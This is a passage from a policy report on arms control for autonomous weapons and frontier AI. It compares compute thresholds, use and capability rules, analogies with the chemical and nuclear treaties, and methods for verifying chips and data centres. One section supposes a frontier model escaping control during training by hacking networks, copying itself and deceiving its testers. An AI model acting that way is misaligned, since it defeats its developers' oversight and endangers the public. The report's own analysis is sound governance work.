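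Separating the two questions was sensible and produced a description broad enough to be useful, but the objections persisted. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" in the part of the text on obligations and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. On the last day of the talks, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the characterisation was only descriptive, that references to control created no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument.

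Austria had warned the year before that a poor definition, adopted only for the sake of consensus, could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries". The working characterisation is better than the kind of definition Austria feared. Because it is provisional, it can do less harm, but states that want a treaty will have to defend it again in 2027 and 2028, when other states may have more to lose if their weapons fall within it.

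### Four tests for frontier AI

"Frontier AI" is an even looser phrase than "autonomous weapon", and an agreement would need something firmer. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, starts at 10^26 FLOP and mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, with heavier duties for companies that have annual revenues above $500 million. Neither law forbids anyone to train a model above its line. (The EU's prohibitions concern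 particular uses of AI, whatever the model's size.)

Compute is easier to measure consistently than any term in the Geneva texts. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and engineers from rival countries should get roughly the same answer from the same records. Whether outsiders can check those records is a problem for verification. The weakness of compute is that people worry about what a model can do, which compute indicates only imperfectly. A huge model may be harmless, while a much smaller one trained on biological data may not be. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

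A second approach is to measure capability directly, such as by testing whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network without help. Maas, as Chesterman describes his book, prefers focusing on capabilities to banning AI techniques, because most techniques are dual-use or do not correspond neatly to a harm. The GGE's description also rests on capability, but it concerns choosing a target, a single function that engineers deliberately build into a weapon. A general-purpose model may have skills that its developers never planned. Test results also depend on the testers' tools and time, and testing can't begin until a model exists. If rival governments had to agree on the tests, they would have an argument similar to the one over "identify" about each task and pass mark.

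The EU's lawmakers combined the first two approaches. The legal test in the AI Act is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model creates only a presumption that it meets this test, which the developer can try to rebut, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. This works because the Commission can decide disputed cases, whereas a treaty without such a body would have to rely on the compute threshold alone.

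The parties could instead name the developers or models they want to cover. There is precedent in arms control, where the 1987 American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles listed the missile types it eliminated. Because so few companies work at the frontier, a short list would cover most of the activity, and naming a company would also cover models it never releases. But a list goes out of date when a newcomer appears or a company moves its research to a subsidiary. Governments would also haggle over particular firms, and a state whose companies were listed would want its rivals' companies listed too.

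The remaining option is a term such as "superintelligence", which usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The term attracts support easily, and the United States has put it in the name of a planned dialogue with China. As a legal test, it resembles China's five criteria, because a developer could deny that its system qualified by pointing to any substantial kind of task that people still do better, just as an army could deny that its weapon qualified by pointing to a stop button. A government can support a ban on superintelligence today without restricting any of its own companies' products. That helps to win signatures, but the government's support is little evidence of what it would accept later. The test also comes too late for a system that might escape human control, because it can be applied only after someone has built the system.

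### How a fixed number drifts

A common estimate of training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, every active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out the correction. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only that fraction goes into the formula.

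Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than twice the EU threshold and about a quarter of California's.

Better model designs, data and training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer two years later needs only a ninth as much compute to match this model, or about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is well below the EU line, so the presumption does not apply to the later model, even though it is as capable as the original, which is still above the line.

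Threefold a year is a reasonable assumption, though the true rate is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. For the model above, that range gives:

| Compute needed halves every | Compute for the same performance after two years | Time until it falls below 10^25 FLOP |
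|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 8.6 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| 8 months | 3.0 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| 14 months | 7.3 × 10^24 | 18 months |

Even at the slowest rate, the successor drops below the line within the two years the GGE has been given to write its next text. But the estimate is based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for skills that matter for safety may fall at a different rate.

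Two other developments make training compute a less reliable measure of capability. One is reasoning at run time, where a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A 200-billion-parameter model performs roughly 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 4 × 10^16 operations, a hundred times as many as one with 1,000. The longer answer may be much better, but a count of training compute excludes these run-time operations, although it includes the training that teaches a model to reason this way.

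The other is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens of text and a 20-billion-parameter model is trained on them. Training the small model takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU also counts the computation used to generate training data, which adds about 8 × 10^23, but the total is only about a tenth of the threshold. The small model will not match the large one at everything, but it may come close on the tasks its developer cares about, which could include the dangerous ones.

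### Who may move the line

Lawmakers usually respond by making the threshold adjustable. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as technology changes, unless the Parliament or the member states object. In California, a state agency is to review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold is less obvious. To keep covering models as capable as the one in the example, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 FLOP to just below the 2.7 × 10^24 that such a model needs after two years of threefold gains. That would bring in many more developers, including some with modest budgets. If the aim is to watch only the most advanced models, regulators should raise the threshold as the leading companies train on more compute. A fixed threshold serves this second aim better than the drift suggests, because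 the leaders will keep crossing it for as long as their training runs grow. But it misses models that later match the leaders' earlier ones with less compute. Those models should matter a great deal to a government worried about help with biological weapons, and less to one worried mainly about an unprecedented system escaping control.

States would have to agree on which danger they were regulating before they could agree on how to adjust a compute threshold, and their choice would determine which countries' companies the rule covered. This is much the same dispute as the one over autonomous weapons, and setting a threshold only postpones it. The delay can still be worthwhile, since the EU and California have rules in force with imperfect thresholds, whereas the CCW's parties spent a decade debating how to define an autonomous weapon and have no new rule. It helps that both legislatures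 tied their thresholds to reporting and testing, because a treaty that prohibited training above 10^25 FLOP would immediately set off a dispute over the number.

If an agreement covers AI models above a numerical threshold, its coverage over time depends on the procedure for changing that threshold. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a good example to follow. If its parties fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the change binds every party without a new ratification. Under a consensus rule, a single government could block a change to the threshold, and as efficiency improved, more capable models would fall below it without anyone having to argue for an exemption.

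## Regulating uses or regulating capabilities

Once negotiators have settled which weapons or models an agreement covers, they have to decide what the agreement limits. A use rule forbids people to do something with a technology, while a capability rule limits who may make or hold it. A speed limit is a use rule, because people may own a car that can do 200 kilometres an hour but may not drive it that fast on a public road. A ban on private machine guns is a capability rule, because owning one is an offence even if the owner never fires it.

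Choosing between regulating uses and regulating capabilities is hardest for dual-use technology, which serves both harmless and harmful purposes, because restricting the capability removes some of the benefits too, but the danger remains if only the uses are restricted.

### Why the weapons talks moved towards use

When Stop Killer Robots began its campaign in 2013, it asked governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. China proposed a ban in 2018 that covered only use. The GGE's elements of September 2026 mainly address how people control and use the weapons, although the group describes the weapons themselves by capability.

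Autonomous weapons are hard to regulate by capability, partly for technical reasons. A loitering munition that hunts tanks needs a camera, a navigation system and recognition software. An army could put the same parts into a version that asks its operator to confirm every target, which hardly anyone wants to ban, and later remove that step with a software update. To prevent this, a capability rule would have to limit the parts, but carmakers and farmers use similar ones. The parts are also cheap. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces use AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These run on computers roughly 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's high-end AI chips.

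Governments did not want to restrict such components. One of the eleven guiding principles of 2019 is that the talks should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology, or access to them. States with advanced weapons programmes had a further reason to prefer rules on use, since they could develop a system, keep it in reserve and decide later how far the rules constrained them.

The CCW has also traditionally regulated the use of weapons, as its full title reflects. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to employ or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently. States may still develop such lasers, and their armies may use other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The Mine Ban Treaty also prohibits production and stockpiling. Anti-personnel mines have almost no function outside war, so the countries that gave up the capability lost nothing of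 civilian value.

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions does impose one duty early in a weapon's life. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. But each government reviews its own weapons, usually in private.

### Chemical weapons and the test of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains the most carefully drafted answer to the dual-use problem. Article II defines a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

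Applying it takes three steps. An official first asks whether the chemical can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Any chemical that can is toxic, however it was made. The official then asks what the holder intends to use it for. The convention permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming and medicine, as well as protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military purposes that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity. Finally, the official checks that the type and quantity of the chemical fit the purpose.

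Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Fifty tonnes of it at a plastics factory is an industrial raw material, but the same amount at an army depot with no use for plastics is almost certainly a chemical weapon. The quantity helps to prove this without direct evidence of the army's intentions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies long before an attack, because states may not develop, produce or stockpile a chemical for a prohibited purpose. It also sets stricter rules for capabilities that have few harmless uses. Shells specifically designed to release toxic chemicals count as weapons even when empty, and parties must destroy their chemical weapons factories. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest of the convention's three lists.

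These lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that inspectors most need to monitor, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not on them. Under the OPCW's guidelines (2019), a chemical's past use as a weapon and its structural similarity to chemicals already on the strictest list are both reasons to add it to that list. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any of the schedules. It was still a chemical weapon because of its purpose, and the parties agreed the following year to add such agents to the schedules. A treaty that banned only listed chemicals would not have covered it, much as a fixed compute threshold misses a model trained more efficiently.

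The criterion's weakness is that chemicals with everyday uses remain available for attacks. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on towns. Nobody could have taken away Syria's chlorine, which it needs to treat drinking water. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* warns that terrorists or lone individuals could also make chemical weapons by converting existing facilities or working in small laboratories, even at home. Each party to the convention therefore has to police its own industry and population.

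### The bargain over nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies more heavily on a capability rule. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency that nuclear material in their civilian programmes stays there. In return, the treaty confirms the parties' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament.

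Nuclear safeguards apply to material regardless of what its owner says it is for. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount from which someone might make a bomb. It tries to detect when that much has been diverted early enough for other governments to respond.

A civilian programme can bring a country close to a weapon. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, while most power reactors need 3–5% and a bomb typically needs about 90%. The early stages of enrichment take the most effort because they remove the most unwanted material. By the standard formula, if the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, reaching 4% takes about two-thirds of the work of reaching 90%. A country can do that much lawfully, under inspection, and then expel the inspectors. North Korea, which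 used plutonium instead, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats military programmes unequally. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons outside inspection. Other parties are barred from having nuclear weapons, but they can arrange to withdraw nuclear material from ordinary safeguards to fuel submarines. Most governments accepted these terms because they had no bomb to give up and wanted reactors, or because they wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons. A similar bargain on AI could offer access to advanced models or chips in return for inspection. That might appeal to countries without frontier developers, but the United States and China already have what it would offer.

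### European AI law and its exemptions

The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Its list of prohibited practices, which took effect in February 2025, consists mostly of use rules. The version lawmakers adopted in 2024 had eight entries, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, and reading emotions at work or in schools. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in a few listed situations. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

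The EU AI Act's prohibitions also forbid selling a system for a banned practice, but the technology itself stays legal. An employer may not use software that reads facial expressions to monitor staff, but a hospital may use it for medical reasons. The Act's testing and reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models are closer to capability rules.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a system also has civilian uses, the Act covers those uses. Campaigners from Stop Killer Robots and ECNL, a legal centre for civil society groups, warn that authorities could use intrusive AI whenever they invoke national security.

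The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty, opened for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024), requires parties to ensure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), it is not intended to regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such". Article 16 comes closest to a ban, but it only requires each party to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, so a government can comply by carrying out the assessment and deciding against a ban.

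The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI excludes national defence altogether, following the Council's founding statute. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this as a "blanket exemption". The convention's explanatory report limits it somewhat, because a dual-use system remains covered when it is used for other purposes.

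The obligations concerning private companies are also loose. Each government may apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU relies on the AI Act. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the available negotiating documents and found that the drafting had reduced protection.

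These concessions helped attract signatures from the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. But in late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards those three. Portfolio quotes the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calling the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but has so far served mainly as a signal.

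| Agreement | What it limits | Military and national security uses |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making, holding and using toxic chemicals for prohibited purposes | Covered; armed forces may protect themselves and use chemicals in ways that do not rely on toxicity |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Acquiring nuclear weapons, with checks on civilian material | Five powers keep weapons outside inspection; others can arrange to use material in submarines |
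| EU AI Act | Listed practices, with duties for the largest models | Outside the Act if exclusively for these purposes |
| Council of Europe convention | AI activities that could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law | Defence excluded; parties may leave out national security |

The weapons treaties apply to armed forces because armed forces were the main danger. The European AI rules come from organisations with little or no authority over defence, so the rules are a poor template for an agreement on frontier AI. A company could sell a model to hospitals under the AI Act and supply a separate version exclusively to an intelligence agency, which the Act would not cover, although both versions would have much the same dangerous capabilities.

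### One biological model under both kinds of rule

A general-purpose model that is good at designing vaccines has to predict which changes would let a virus evade the immune system, and the same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus. AI built for drug discovery has already been repurposed to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them absent from official watchlists, according to research cited by Gupta and Reddie.

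The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already sets a use rule through its general purpose criterion, which prohibits biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A government could extend its domestic law to cover the design of such agents and require AI companies to refuse dangerous requests. A capability rule would instead apply first to the developer of the AI system.

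| Moment | Use rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No duty | The developer notifies a regulator and may have to leave out some biological data |
| Before release | No duty, or a duty to build in refusals | The developer tests the model; if it is too capable, only approved laboratories get access |
| When someone asks for help | The user must not seek a weapon; the company refuses and perhaps reports the request | The company checks that the user has approval |
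| After misuse | Police and courts pursue the user | The regulator also examines whether the developer met its duties |

The use rule leaves the vaccine laboratory almost undisturbed, but the company has to recognise a harmful purpose from a few lines of text. It might receive 10 million biology requests a month, 100 of them from people planning harm. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would flag about 10,100 requests, fewer than 1% of them dangerous, and miss five dangerous ones. Reviewing the flagged requests costs the company money and delays legitimate researchers, so enforcing even a use rule burdens harmless work.

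The filter also works only while the model stays on the company's computers. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), users can run the model on their own machines and remove the safeguards. The ban on making weapons still applies to these users, but the company can neither see their requests nor recall the model. Only a capability rule that takes effect before publication would help.

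### What each kind of rule costs

The best argument for use rules is that most people who have a dangerous capability never do any harm with it. Chesterman cites the 2001 US restrictions on stem-cell research as an example of acting too early, since they caused the country to fall behind. He also draws on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Acting early on a technology is easy, but regulators know little about its effects. If they wait, they learn more, but changing course becomes expensive. Use rules suit a regulator who prefers to wait. They may also be easier for governments to accept. Chesterman notes growing support for one such rule, a red line that would keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

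Rules on use can also be too broad. Read literally, a 1984 US law against computer misuse made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by prison.

The more serious weakness of use rules is that they can be broken in secret. The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a vast covert weapons programme that breached it. The convention had no inspectors, and much of the work took place in institutes with a plausible civilian purpose. Use rules also depend on deterrence, which works badly on people who expect to escape detection or don't care about punishment. Convicting someone after they have started an epidemic would achieve little.

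Gupta and Reddie argue for considering capability as well as intent, which is "difficult to prove and insufficient for prevention". They define the weaponization of AI as either the intentional use of a system to cause harm or its "objective immediate capability" to do so. A system that can design novel pathogens meets this definition whatever its developer intended, but a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not.

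The "or" in this definition makes it very broad. A public health laboratory's vaccine model might count as weaponized as soon as it passed a test, even if nobody there intended harm. Gupta and Reddie want independent testers to measure dangerous skills and governments to use the results to set export and disclosure rules, rather than ban every such system. That is reasonable, but the tests have to measure more than knowledge. As they point out, a model may answer detailed questions about dangerous chemicals without being able to work out how to make one. Rules based on a test of knowledge alone would therefore restrict too many models.

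Capability rules also need more intrusive checks. To find out what a model can do, an inspector may need access to the model and its training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A government would be even more reluctant to show its military models to a rival. Large companies can afford secure facilities and reporting, but a university laboratory often cannot.

The case for limiting a capability, rather than only its uses, depends largely on how many steps separate the capability from the harm. Someone with a design for a pathogen still has to obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory, and each step gives the authorities another chance to intervene. If most would-be attackers would fail at those steps anyway, well-enforced rules on use may be enough. The case for limiting the model gets stronger as AI helps with more of the steps. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests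 a compromise, which is to apply a broad test of purpose to most chemicals and strict limits to the few that have little peaceful use. This is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its skill with vaccines is not separate from its skill with pathogens. The closest equivalents are probably limits on particular training data or on who may use the most advanced biological functions.

### Harm that no user intends

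Rules on use judge what a person does or intends, so they are badly suited to the danger that a frontier AI system will escape its developers' control. A developer who trained such a system for medical research would satisfy a general purpose criterion for AI even if the system could escape, because the purpose would be permitted and the type and amount of equipment would match it.

Harm could also occur before anyone outside the company uses the system. A model could break out of a test environment during development, when the AI Act largely does not apply. The Council of Europe convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception arguably covers a dangerous test, but the convention would still leave the choice of precautions to the government.

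Biological research has posed a similar problem. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox. The virus almost certainly came from a research laboratory in the same building. The research was peaceful, so the Biological Weapons Convention permitted it. Under pressure from the World Health Organization, laboratories around the world then destroyed their smallpox stocks or handed them over, and by 1984 only two, one American and one Soviet, officially held the virus. In practice, this was a rule about capabilities, and it worked without anyone having to suspect the scientists of bad intentions. It helped that few laboratories held the virus and that they had little to lose by giving it up, which is not true of companies developing frontier AI.

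In the autonomous weapons talks, the ICRC has proposed a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, which would regulate the system rather than the commander's purpose. A commander still chooses when and where to activate a weapon, and investigators know whom to question afterwards. But a model that escaped during training might do harm in places its developers had never considered.

Supporters of use rules could respond by proposing a ban on reckless operation, such as giving a powerful model unsupervised control of a power grid or running it without a working way to shut it down. Such a ban would be worth having, but to obey it, an operator would have to know whether the model is dangerous and whether the shutdown mechanism would work against it. A regulator would have to require tests of both before the model ran freely, and the strictness of those tests would depend on the model's capabilities.

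Choosing which capability to limit is difficult too. Candidates include a system's ability to break into computer networks, copy itself to other machines and deceive the people who test it, but researchers do not know what combination would be enough for it to escape control. EU law addresses loss of control through its duties for the largest models rather than its list of prohibited practices. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which helps developers meet those duties, includes loss of control among the risks they should assess. Duties suit this risk better than a ban, because a developer cannot comply with a ban on something that happens by accident. A developer can test for warning signs and stop if it finds them, but someone outside the company has to be able to check that it did.

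## Verification and the role of computing power

To verify that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, inspectors have usually relied on things they could count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 American–Soviet missile treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. They are right about autonomy in weapons but too pessimistic about the training of very large models.

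### Looking for autonomy inside a weapon

Suppose an inspector visits a depot that holds the loitering munition described earlier. A software setting determines whether the weapon waits for its operator's approval or attacks the first matching target, so the inspector could take it apart without learning which setting the army will use in a war. Even if it were set to wait for approval during the inspection, a soldier could change the setting a few minutes after she left.

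Reading the software would help a little, but few armies would open it to a foreign inspector, because the code would also show an enemy what the munition recognises and how to hide from it. The inspector would also need some assurance that all the other munitions ran the same code and that nobody would update it the following week. Even with full access, she would find that the part that recognises tanks is mostly numbers produced by training. Researchers are trying to translate such numbers into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods are not yet mature enough to give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

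The setting matters less under the GGE's description, which covers any munition able to choose its own target. But the inspector would have to establish that a supposedly ordinary munition's software lacks this ability, which is harder than finding out whether someone has switched it on. Most of the group's proposed rules also concern how people control a weapon during an attack, which nobody can observe at a depot.

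Battlefield observations give some clues about whether people are choosing the targets. If three operators launch 500 munitions within a few minutes, they are probably not approving each target. If a munition loses its radio link and then hits a moving vehicle, it probably found the vehicle by itself. But an operator may have chosen that vehicle before the link failed, and outsiders rarely know when the link failed.

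### Records of human control

In 2013 members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed tamper-proof records as a way to check the attack instead of the weapon. In such a scheme, the weapon system keeps a timestamped record of what its sensors detected, what the operator saw and which commands the operator gave. A computer then calculates a hash of the record, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. The army sends the hash to an international body and keeps the record secret. If another state later disputes an attack, the body asks for only that record, recalculates the hash and checks whether it matches the one the army sent.

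A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the army filed it, but the record may have been false from the start. Software could imitate an operator pressing the approval button. A real operator might approve 40 targets in a minute with very little judgment, and the record would still show human control. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it has to transmit its record first, and an army can blame a missing record on jamming. The scheme also depends on the army fitting recorders to all its weapons, and on someone suspecting the right attack.

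Such records could still help an honest army show that it had controlled a disputed strike, and could help its courts. They are much less useful against a government that intends to cheat, and the CCW has no inspectorate to collect them.

### The biological weapons talks of 2001

States have signed arms control agreements without inspectors before. From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no verification system. Its parties are supposed to exchange yearly declarations, but no inspector checks them and many governments do not send one.

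In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues see the same obstacles in autonomous weapons as in biological weapons, since developers in both fields can work with civilian equipment and turn a harmless product to a harmful use. They add that the powers that blocked the biological weapons protocol in 2001 now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. This fits the United States, which ended the biological weapons talks, but Russia did more to weaken the text on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2026.

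The convention is not unusual. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no form of oversight. By their count, states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Governments will evidently sign treaties they cannot check, but they tend to give up things they can do without. A government that sees little military use for biological weapons loses little if a rival secretly keeps some. If it believed that a rival's secret AI programme could leave it far behind, it would want much better evidence of compliance before restraining its own companies.

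### Why computing power is different

An AI model, its training data and the program that trains it are all files that anyone with access can easily copy, which makes them about as hard to track as the software in a munition. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on this difference. It lists four useful properties: large collections of chips are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of power, suppliers can refuse to deliver to a buyer, engineers can measure how much computation a chip performs, and only a few companies can make the chips.

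*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies make up the supply chain for frontier chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. A government that wanted a secret supply of frontier chips would have to reproduce this whole chain in secret, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider infeasible for now.

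For this reason, many proposals treat chips as a counterpart to the nuclear material that international inspectors track. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and reports the objection that AI is digital and hard to detect. This is true of finished models and small experiments, but a frontier training run leaves a much larger physical trace.

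### The size of a frontier training run

The trace follows from a few multiplications. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so in that time the chip performs

4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, therefore needs 10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21), or about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts, roughly the average use of 37,000 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten assume roughly one kilowatt per chip, which would give 32 megawatts.

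The same arithmetic applies to other proposed limits. Koopmanschap and Barten found four treaty proposals that would ban training above a stated amount of compute, with limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Where the figure appears | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Strictest of the four proposed bans | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; one proposed ban | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
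| 10^26 | California's law | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^27 | Two proposed bans | 320,000 | 450 MW |

Satellites can probably find the sites in the last two rows. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, mainly because of cooling. A site above that size usually has tall cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At one megawatt, a data centre can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite pictures was tested and found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers with public images.

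The strictest proposals therefore set their limits where verification is weakest. A run at the EU's threshold would fit into a 4.5-megawatt site. A violator could also make up for a small site by running it longer. A site of just under 10 megawatts holds about 7,000 of these chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over 13 months. A treaty that relied on satellites would need to account for how long a site could run as well as its size.

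### Two ways to cheat

A government that wanted to break a limit on training could misuse a declared data centre or build an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, organises its survey of methods around these two possibilities. Inspectors have to check that the declared work took place and obeyed the rules, that declared sites did no other large-scale work, and that no large site is missing from the declarations.

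A violator will choose the route least likely to be discovered. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching misuse at a declared site and a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, the relevant figure is 20%, and better monitoring of declared sites would not raise it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that they focus more on declared sites than on finding hidden ones.

### Registries and inspections

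A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and record its every owner and location until it was destroyed. Sastry and colleagues discussed an international version in 2024. The registry would depend on the few companies that make these chips for its first entries, and inspectors would then visit data centres to check whether the chips were where the registry listed them.

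Companies could check some chips' locations remotely. A trusted computer at a known place sends a chip a coded question and measures how long the reply takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can only make a chip appear farther away than it is. The method would be precise enough to tell many countries apart, though not to identify a building, and it works only if nobody has extracted the chip's secret key.

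*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald selected methods that American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year to enforce existing US export controls. They think the same methods could help monitor a future international agreement. However, export controls cover only chips sold abroad, and a treaty partner would also want to know about the chips that stayed in the United States.

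Old chips are the hardest to register. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but located sites holding only 15% of the total. It used public sources and concentrated on the largest sites, so governments could find many more. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for. If these performed like the chip in the calculation above, they would be enough for about 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP.

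Once inspectors know about a site, they can count its chips, install sealed cameras and look for hidden rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. The number of large sites is manageable. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, though it probably missed some in China and in private companies. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

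Inspections would also have to be frequent. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. At that speed, a government could build a site and finish a 90-day training run within seven months, so an annual inspection might find the building only after the model was complete. Inspectors also couldn't tell what the chips had been doing just by walking through the site.

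### Evidence from the chips

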